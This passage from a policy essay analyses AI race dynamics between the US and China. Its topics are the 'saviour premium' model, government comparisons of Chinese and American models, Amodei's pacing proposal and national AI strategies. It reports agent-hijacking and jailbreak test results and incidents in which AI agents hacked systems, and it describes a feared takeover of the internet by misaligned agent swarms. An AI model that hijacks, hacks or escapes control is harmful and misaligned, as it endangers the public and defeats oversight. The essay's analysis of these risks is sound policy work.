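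More players make trust harder to establish. If any one of five rivals could cause the catastrophe by accelerating, and the payoffs stayed the same, being 60% confident that all five would hold back would require being about 90% confident in each, assuming they decide independently. With only two host countries, an agreement between governments would have few parties. But each government would also have to be sure it could control its own companies, and a third country that caught up could undo the agreement.

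## The belief that domestic developers will build safer AI than foreign rivals

A government may want its own developers to be first because it thinks they will be more careful than a rival's. Speed then looks like a safety measure, and a strong fear of catastrophe may lead the government to go faster.

### Control and use

People who hold this belief often claim both that domestic developers are less likely to lose control of their systems and that the domestic government would put powerful AI to better use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes both claims in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risks that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Even if the projects avoid those risks, he adds, they could dominate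 democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The claim that domestic developers will keep AI under better control concerns the accident risk that countries share. If American developers really were safer, their building advanced AI first would also reduce the danger of an accident for Chinese residents. The claim that they will use AI better divides the two countries, because each would rather hold the power itself. In models of AI races, this second claim increases enmity, which makes both sides less careful.

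People who would still want their side to win if every system were certain to stay under control are relying on a claim about how AI will be used. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. That argument would hold even if all systems were controllable, so it concerns use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a remark Amodei made in January 2026 that also concerns use: "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He went on to name AI companies as the next tier of risk, so his worry about misuse extends to domestic developers.

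Some Chinese researchers distrust American companies in much the same way. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He expects AI to overtake his own skills, but he keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would develop it anyway. He objects to an American lead because of who would control AI, rather than because he thinks American AI would be more likely to escape control.

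### The saviour premium

In the basic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss from a catastrophe, D, cancels out because the danger is the same whoever deploys the system. The paper then lets a state believe that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If the winner takes the whole prize, the advantage of leading over following becomes:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

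The last term is the "saviour premium", the value to a state of preventing the rival from deploying a more dangerous system. With D = 100 and a believed difference of 0.1, the premium adds 10 to the reward for being first. If D doubles, so does the premium, which means that greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race.

The premium also lowers the prize at which a state deploys, to:

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

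In the earlier example, where deployment cost 1 and the system had a 60% chance of being safe, rivals deployed once the prize exceeded 1.67. If a state believes its rival's system has only a 50% chance of being safe, its threshold falls to −15, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. 
Believing that its own system is just one percentage point more likely to be safe than its rival's would lower the threshold to zero.

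The same term can also slow a state down. A state that gave its rival a 70% chance would wait until the prize reached 18.3. If both states knew which of them was safer, the safer one would speed up and the other would slow down. But if each thinks it is safer, both speed up, even though they cannot both be right. If each believes it has a 10-point advantage, at least one is wrong by 10 points or more. The paper attributes this kind of belief to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all American companies, at most one of which can be the safest.

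Concern for foreigners makes this problem worse. In most of the argument about national and global optima, a host state that counted harm abroad would slow down. But a state that believes its own developers are safer would hurry, to protect people in both countries. If it counted its rival's loss of 100 as well as its own, its premium would be 20 instead of 10.

This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Suppose the state's system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 15%. If the chance that the rival deploys is only one in three, holding back also carries a 5% risk, so deploying first has no safety advantage. If the chance is lower than that, deploying first increases the risk, even though the state is right that its system is safer.

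### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom and colleagues coined the term "unilateralist's curse" in 2016 for a problem that can arise even when everyone means well. If any one of several parties can take an action that affects them all, the party most optimistic about the action effectively decides for everyone, so they can all be harmed if that party alone is mistaken.

Suppose five developers could each release the same unsafe system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If release required three of them to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.9%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because developers who rely on similar tests tend to make the same mistakes.

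*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the curse, but the two have different causes. The curse comes from errors of judgement, and the party least worried about an action takes it. The premium affects even a state that judges correctly, and it grows with the state's fear of catastrophe.

However, the two can reinforce each other. Suppose three developers' systems each have a 90% chance of being safe, but the developers estimate their own chances at 88%, 90% and 96% while judging each other's correctly. With D at 100, their premiums are −2, 0 and 6, so the developer that most overrates its own safety has the strongest reason to go first.

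### Why the safer side may still be wrong to hurry

Even if one side is safer, hurrying helps only if the higher chance that it wins outweighs the extra danger from haste. Suppose that when neither side hurries, each wins half the time, with a risk of catastrophe of 5% if the safer side wins and 15% if its rival does. The total risk is 10%. The table shows how it changes:

| | Chance that the safer side wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Total risk |
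|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side hurries | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Safer side hurries, and both systems become riskier | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Safer side hurries, and only its own system becomes riskier | 80% | 8% | 15% | 9.4% |
| Both sides hurry, and the odds stay even | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Raising the safer side's chance of winning from 50% to 80% would by itself cut the total risk by three percentage points, to 7%. Haste adds five points in the second row, which outweighs that gain and makes hurrying the wrong decision, even though the safer side's system is still only half as risky as its rival's. In the third row, haste adds 2.4 points. If the rival's risk stays at 15%, the safer side can let its own rise to 8.75% before hurrying does more harm than good.

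Much depends on how the rival responds. If it speeds up too and the odds return to even, neither side gains an advantage and the risk is 50 percent higher than at the start.

Even if one side really is safer, overestimating its advantage can also lead it to hurry when it shouldn't. Suppose the true risks without haste are 8% and 12%, which still give a total risk of 10%. If the safer side hurries as in the third row and its own risk rises by three points, the total becomes 11.2% instead of the 9.4% it expected. Whether hurrying reduces the total risk therefore depends on how much safer that side is and how much risk haste adds, as well as on which side is safer.

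### What the comparative tests measure

The most detailed public comparisons come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. It tested two kinds of attack:

- In agent hijacking, an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions that divert it from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
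- In jailbreaking, a user words a request so as to get around a model's refusals. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%.

These large differences should worry anyone who builds products on DeepSeek's models. But both tests involve a person attacking or misusing the system. A model that resists every hijacking attempt can still pursue unintended aims of its own, so the results provide little evidence about loss of control.

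The gap looked smaller in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined a model from another Chinese developer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and placed it in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Since the models and attacks differed from those in the 2025 evaluation, the two evaluations don't establish a trend for Chinese developers as a whole.

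GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the developer's choice to publish the weights may matter more than how often the model refuses.

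In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability, so this finding can't show that American safeguards are better.

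The results on capability complicate the belief that American developers build safer AI, because a system that is worse at hacking is also less able to break out of its developer's control. The agents in the Hugging Face attack and the similar incidents described earlier belonged to American developers, and those incidents are closer to loss of control than anything in the jailbreaking tests.

A higher number of reported incidents would not prove that American developers are more dangerous than Chinese ones. If American companies ran ten times as many agents as Chinese companies and detected twice as large a share of incidents, they would report twenty times as many incidents even if their systems were equally safe. A fair comparison would need similar disclosure rules in both countries and some measure of how much each developer uses its agents.

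CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre has since changed its name, and its duties now include working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI explains its methods in detail, and anyone can download the Chinese models to check some of its results. But its hijacking and safeguard tests matter most here, and it keeps them private, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

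In August 2026, Z.ai judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay shows that Z.ai gave some weight to the risk of misuse, though two weeks is short for a release it cannot reverse.

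Together, the tests support the claim that several Chinese models had weaker protection against misuse than leading American ones. They do not measure π_self − π_rival, because that difference concerns the safety of a future, far more capable system.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the best-known recent argument for keeping a lead, but he also wants to slow down. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He therefore wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

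Under his plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators employee-level access, including to its training processes. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

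Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China, since Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down more. A lead therefore gives them time to work on safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar case for extending the American lead, and adds that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

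Democracies' current lead over China may not give them enough time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but one estimate from late 2026 suggests that the best Chinese models trail by nine months at most. If that is right, democracies could not slow down by even a year without losing the lead. His plan therefore depends on China also slowing down, by agreement or because of restrictions. He wants to keep American limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and expects his measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

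Slowing a rival, unlike hurrying, can raise the safer side's chance of winning without making either system riskier. In the example above, if restrictions raised that chance to 80%, the total risk would fall from 10% to 7%. This benefit would disappear if the restricted rival cut corners to catch up and its risk doubled to 30%. Amodei's proposal is therefore more defensible than a plain call to race, provided that American developers are safer and use the extra time for safety work.

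Neither condition is sure to hold. Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which fits poorly with his claim that US companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. His proposed evaluators could provide better evidence about American developers, but not about how Chinese projects compare. President Trump has called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, so the government may prefer to keep any extra lead rather than give it up for safety.

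Some safety measures would barely reduce America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. This blogger's rough estimate does not cover a slowdown of a year or two. But if it is about right, concern about China is a poor reason to reject ordinary safety rules.

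### Replies from China and the United States

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to the essay, saying that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A day earlier, a top Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

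Several Chinese experts questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said he wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction in seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. Global Times is a state-run newspaper with its own interest. Amodei's claim could also be true even if he has a commercial motive. Xiang's point is harder to dismiss, because a country that expects restrictions whether or not it cooperates has less reason to slow down.

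Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China's standards body, working with its internet regulator, wants AI development monitored because the technology may go beyond human control. This official concern weakens the idea that only American institutions take the danger of accidents seriously, though it does not show that Chinese developers manage that danger well.

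American critics asked who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leading company benefits from limits on the companies behind it, so its claim to be the safest is weak evidence.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the case for a lead vague because countries can be ahead in different areas, such as cyber defence, robotics or manufacturing. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey China's government. The two claims are compatible if escape is possible but unlikely; if the risk of losing control were 15%, a Chinese system would still have an 85% chance of obeying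 its owners. But the more likely a system is to escape, the less it matters which government meant to use it.

Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead might provoke China to attack first, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics in which Taiwan is one possible target. In the example where restrictions on the rival cut the total risk from 10% to 7%, an added 3% chance of a war as harmful as the catastrophe would cancel the benefit.

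## How official national strategies weigh advantage against catastrophic risk

Governments use official documents to explain why they want to lead in AI and how much danger they will accept to do so. These documents are imperfect evidence of motives, since governments write them partly to impress rivals, voters and companies. They are easier to compare on four points: whether the government names catastrophic risk, whether it counts harm to foreigners, whether it treats safety as a goal or as an obstacle to competitiveness, and whether any binding measure follows.

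### The American reversal of January 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI listed eight guiding principles, the first of which was that AI "must be safe and secure". The order required developers to test their systems and report to the government, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes the order as mainly promoting innovation, with minimal binding constraints on developing models. Both descriptions can be right, because a developer that has to report a test result may still be free to release the system.

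Biden's government also sought agreements abroad. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that the administration introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported, including China. But when it signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, it sought exemptions for private companies. Even a government that often talked about safety was reluctant to let an international agreement bind its developers.

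President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. A new order (Federal Register, 2025) gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The new order's stated policy was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI in order to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

The United States' share of the gains and harms from AI cannot by itself explain this reversal. The country captured about the same share of AI's benefits in February 2025 as it had two months earlier, and it would have borne about the same share of a catastrophe. The two presidents must have differed in how they judged the danger, how much they valued a lead in AI, or what they thought of regulation in general.

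### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a race for "global dominance" and promises economic and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. It also names dangers that could become catastrophic. It says powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that AI could open new ways to make harmful pathogens. The plan does not mention human extinction or loss of control, although it concedes that any given frontier system is hard to predict because the inner workings of such systems are poorly understood.

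The plan proposes to address that problem through research on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a particular output), control and robustness. It justifies this research on military grounds: commanders can't easily rely on unpredictable AI where lives are at stake, so understanding it better would let the United States use it more fully. The plan mostly treats regulation as "red tape", and would have federal agencies limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective.

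The plan is firmest about synthetic DNA. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The White House also wants allies to adopt such screening, which would protect people abroad. But screening DNA orders does not slow AI developers. Testing frontier models might, and the plan calls for those tests to be done "in partnership" with the companies.

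The plan describes foreigners as customers, allies and adversaries, but never as people whom an American system might harm. Even its case for testing American models is partly that their risks are "a preview" of what adversaries will have later.

### Speed over "imperfect alignment"

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Department of War's own AI strategy in a memorandum to senior military leaders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

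Hegseth doesn't define alignment, and he is writing about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly companies develop it, so his sentence isn't an official judgement that winning a race would justify a risk of extinction. But he does decide a trade-off between two risks without estimating either.

The practical instructions also put speed first. The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and suppliers' ability to support this becomes a main purchasing criterion. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and wants officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". These orders bind the department, which makes them firmer than almost all the safety measures in the Action Plan. New contracts must also permit "any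 lawful use" of the AI, which conflicts with the limits Anthropic tried to place on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth's comparison could be correct for Americans but wrong for the world. Suppose that faster adoption spares Americans 10 units of expected harm in war but adds 6 units of expected harm from accidents at home and another 6 abroad. It would then reduce expected harm to Americans by 4 units but increase the worldwide total by 2, leaving aside what the enemy loses.

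Other countries' armed forces have also accepted more risk to move quickly. Kraus quotes a 2025 NATO summary that refers to winning a "technology adoption race" and treats some procedural risk as an inherent part of it. Most NATO members have no frontier developer, so some states want military speed even though they don't expect to keep most of the economic gain.

### Voluntary tests and a voluntary accord

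Trump moved partway back towards testing in June 2026. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But it provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and the voluntary pre-release access described earlier. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

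Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, describes the final version as scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. If the report about Sacks is right, one former adviser delayed the country's main frontier safety measure by almost two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of the state as a single actor working out its best strategy.

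The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its language is the most inclusive of the recent American texts. The signatories want a positive future for "the American people and the world" and a safe one "for everyone", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

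Each company promises four layers of protection:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

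Nothing in the accord forces a company to keep these promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary, and *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (Calea Europeană, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories say it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

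The reference to everyone's safety also does little to protect people abroad. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the text contains no promise to warn foreign governments.

### Trump at the United Nations and in Shenzhen

On 22 September, a week before the accord, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international supervision of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Vanguard, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres took nearly the opposite view, counting runaway AI among the existential threats (Qazinform, *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address*, 2026). Guterres has no domestic developers or voters, so his position is probably the closest any official comes to a global view.

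Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. China's foreign ministry recorded him as calling for cooperation with China on "super intelligence", the term he now prefers to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the two leaders.

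Trump's usual reason for not slowing down is that China would get ahead. A scholar of international relations disputes this in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power by distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does.

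The analogy is probably too strong, since Chinese companies also do original research. If half of China's progress came from copying American models and the United States halved its own speed, China's speed would fall by a quarter. The American lead would still shrink, but only half as fast as it would if China's progress were independent, which would weaken Trump's argument without refuting it.

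### China's support for rules and its limits

China's official texts put more emphasis on humanity as a whole than American ones do. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after the American plan in July 2025, describes AI as an international public good and proposes shared work on risk testing and emergency response. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, goes further than any of the Trump administration's documents by warning of a loss of control that could threaten human survival. Neither Chinese text binds developers by itself.

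Like the American government, the Chinese government wants the economic gains from AI, but it sees less conflict between growth and regulation. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for spreading AI through the whole economy and mention better governance alongside that aim.

President Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that the world needed a "consensus-based global governance framework".

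None of this commits China to going slower. When Amodei proposed a slowdown that would preserve a democratic lead, Beijing accused him of fearmongering. Chatham House adds that China cannot accept verification if it means giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Without some form of verification, a country can promise to keep AI under human control without giving up much. The country that is behind also stands to gain more from international rules that bind the leader, so self-interest could explain China's diplomacy just as well as concern for humanity.

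China's domestic rules are better evidence that it takes some risks seriously, because they burden its own companies. It adopted its first major AI regulations in 2021. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting of serious incidents and place the most advanced systems in a separate tier. But domestic rules can also serve the Communist Party's control over information, and they protect Chinese residents first.

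### Europe's retreat

The European Union has none of the most advanced AI developers, and it has adopted the strictest binding rules. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models are capable enough to create "systemic risk". The act defines that risk by its impact on the EU market, so harm outside the EU doesn't directly count, even under this law. People elsewhere still benefit if a developer makes its model safer everywhere in order to sell it in Europe.

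European governments have since become less keen on such rules. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. Chatham House attributes the change to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. It also notes that the act came with only about €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026.

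France comes close to being a test case for the theory. Kraus reports that France was the first to propose extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such regulation, and the three asked for voluntary self-regulation so that Europeans could compete in the "global race of AI". In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

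France's expected share of the gains had risen while its share of the harm from a catastrophe had not changed, and it began to ask for less restraint, as the a/h ratio predicts. But this is only one case, and the release of ChatGPT had meanwhile raised everyone's hopes of profit. Lobbying by a well-connected company could also have produced the same result, even if the French public stood to gain very little.

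Britain's record is more mixed. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and gave its new AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, though Chatham House estimates that major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. The government later renamed it the AI Security Institute, joined the United States in refusing to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement, and kept delaying its promised legislation.

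The British institute still tests frontier models, including Chinese ones, and people everywhere benefit from what it learns. A state that considered only the benefits to its own residents would be tempted to leave such work to others. Britain may fund the institute for the influence and expertise it brings, but the funding is slight evidence that Britain is not completely indifferent to the rest of the world.

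### Do states with little to gain ask for restraint?

If governments followed their national optimum in the basic model, poorer countries without frontier developers would be the loudest advocates of a slowdown.

Official national strategies mostly do not weigh advantage against catastrophic risk. According to Chatham House, many countries in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing ahead of regulation, and middle powers have become somewhat less willing to adopt strict rules because they fear being cut off from frontier technology. India's national guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their principles.

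This counts against a simple version of the theory, but a weak state may ask for what it can get instead of what it would most like. In the basic model, the non-host state gets a thousandth of the gain and bears a hundredth of the harm. If the host has chosen a speed of 0.4, the state gains 0.004 and expects to lose 0.04. Persuading the host to slow down to 0.2 would make the state better off by 0.028, while an access deal that tripled its share of the gain would add only 0.008.

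Now suppose a plea for restraint has a 10% chance of success and a request for access has a 90% chance. The plea has an expected value of 0.0028 and the request 0.0072, so the state asks for access even though it would prefer that the host slow down. A non-host government that demands access is therefore not necessarily content with the pace of development. It may expect a plea for restraint to fail, doubt the danger, or have urgent needs at home.

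Some non-host states have still passed laws, and GCSP's commentary names South Korea and Brazil. The South Korean law considers how many calculations went into training a model, with a reference point of about 10²⁶, along with the system's capability and its effects on society. But Kraus cites commentators who find it far friendlier to innovation than the EU's act, and South Korea has AI companies and chipmakers that stand to gain. Australia promised its tougher rules only after an American AI agent had broken into a government website, which made the possible harm easier to picture but didn't reduce the country's gains from AI.

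### The documents side by side

The table applies the four questions to five of the texts. The entries involve judgement, and another reader might classify some of them differently.

| Document | Catastrophic risks named | Harm to foreigners | Role of safety | Binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, pathogens | Absent | Aid to military strength; regulation is a cost | Proposed rule on DNA screening |
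| War Department strategy, 2026 | None, apart from "imperfect alignment" | Absent | Cost | Orders to adopt AI faster |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Biological, chemical and cyber threats, unintended hacking | Covered by "everyone" | Goal | None |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Weapons, loss of control | Covered by concern for humanity | Goal, alongside development | None by itself |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks of the most capable models | Mostly indirect | Goal | Duties on developers selling in the EU |

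The binding measures in these five texts protect the issuing government's own residents or serve its armed forces. No binding rule accompanies the texts' broadest expression of concern for humanity.

A systematic study would code many national strategies in this way and check whether a country's likely ratio of gain to harm predicts the answers. Existing comparisons are cruder. Kraus searched the 2025 AI statement of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and found no mention of the word "safety". The group's 2023 code of conduct had covered even models that replicate themselves. Six of the seven members are not host countries, so the change again fits competition for the gains better than the restraint expected of non-host states. But counting a word in one document is a weak test, since a government can stop using the word while continuing its testing, as Britain did.

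GCSP's commentary draws on more countries and finds agreement on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that operators cannot control. It doesn't give a sample or coding rules, so it can't show how common each concern is. Its finding that governments disagree most about loss of control is plausible, because preventing it may require a government's own developers to slow down, while every government wants to keep weapons from terrorists and can do so without giving up a lead over its rivals.

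### Which motives fit the evidence?

Several motives could explain these strategies. A government may disregard people in other countries, doubt the danger, exaggerate its position to bargain, or sincerely believe that its own lead is safest for everyone.

American state laws suggest that lawmakers want to protect their own residents from AI risks but give little thought to foreigners. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control, and New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours. Lawmakers would have little reason to pass such laws if they thought the danger was imaginary. But companies report to state authorities and have no matching duty to warn foreign governments. OpenAI took 29 days to notify Australia after documenting the Medicare breach, nearly ten times New York's limit.

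California is a hard case for the theory. Several leading developers are based there, but the state has only about 0.5% of the world's people. Its ratio of gain to harm in a global pandemic is therefore probably higher than that of the United States as a whole, so under the theory it should be among the governments least willing to regulate, yet it has adopted reporting rules. A weaker form of the theory still fits, because those rules put little burden on developers and the governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. A high ratio seems to limit how strict the rules are without preventing them.

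The federal government has tried to restrain the states. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would set federal rules while temporarily overriding some state laws. Residents of California and New York would be among those less well protected if their states' laws were overturned and not replaced. Neglect of foreigners therefore can't explain the federal effort, which must have some other cause, such as doubt about the danger, fear of China or the influence of the companies.

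Doubt about catastrophic risk seems to play a part. Business Standard reports that Trump has dismissed worst-case scenarios as a "hoax". His government nevertheless set up tests for cyber risks, and the accord's promise about unintended hacking followed a summer in which AI agents had done such hacking. A government that responds to incidents is at least partly open to evidence, but it may accept dangers it has seen, such as hacking, while rejecting those nobody has seen, such as extinction.

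Trump's speech at the UN is poor evidence of any motive specific to AI. Kraus lists the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the Open Skies Treaty among the commitments that Trump left or moved to leave in his first term. A president with that record would probably have rejected global AI rules whatever he thought of the risk. His call in Shenzhen for cooperation with China, if the Chinese account is accurate, suggests that he might accept a bilateral deal that he would refuse at the UN. His tough public position could be meant to secure such a deal, but only an offer would show this.

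The belief that an American lead is safest for everyone would explain the talk of winning, but it fits less well with Hegseth's acceptance of imperfect alignment. As a state gives up safety, its saviour premium shrinks, until it has no safety reason to lead. A government that wanted to lead for the world's sake would therefore make the safety of its own systems its highest priority, and would be willing to give up some of its lead to protect it. The Action Plan's research on control is a modest step in that direction, but the plan does not commit anyone to waiting for the results.

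## Sharing safety technology with strategic rivals

A government that cannot stop a rival from building dangerous systems may still be able to make them safer by sharing safety technology. Sharing can serve the government's own interest, even though it helps the rival, if an accident in the rival's country would also harm people at home. The United States faced this choice several times with nuclear weapons and now faces it with AI.

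### When sharing is worthwhile

Let Δp be the amount by which sharing would lower the rival's accident risk, and L the loss to the sharer's own residents if the accident happened. Let S be the strategic cost of a rival that becomes more capable or bolder. A country that counts only its own residents should share if:

Δp × L > S

Suppose L is 100 and sharing would lower the rival's risk from 10% to 6%. The benefit to the sharer is 4, so it should share if the resulting strategic disadvantage is 1 but not if it is 6.

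Sharing benefits the world more than it benefits the sharer. If the sharer bears a quarter of the harm, an accident would do 400 in harm worldwide, and the lower risk would be worth 16 to the world. The sharer's strategic loss, S, would cancel out for the world if the rival gained exactly what the sharer lost. If S is 6, sharing would leave the sharer with a net loss of 2, so it would withhold the technology and the world would miss the gain of 16.

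In the preemption model, the size of a catastrophe did not affect when rivals deployed, because a state could not change the danger from its rival's system. Sharing safety technology changes that danger, so a state has more reason to share when the possible loss is larger. Sharing can also make the state less eager to deploy quickly, because its saviour premium would disappear if the shared methods made its rival's system as safe as its own.

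### Locks on nuclear warheads

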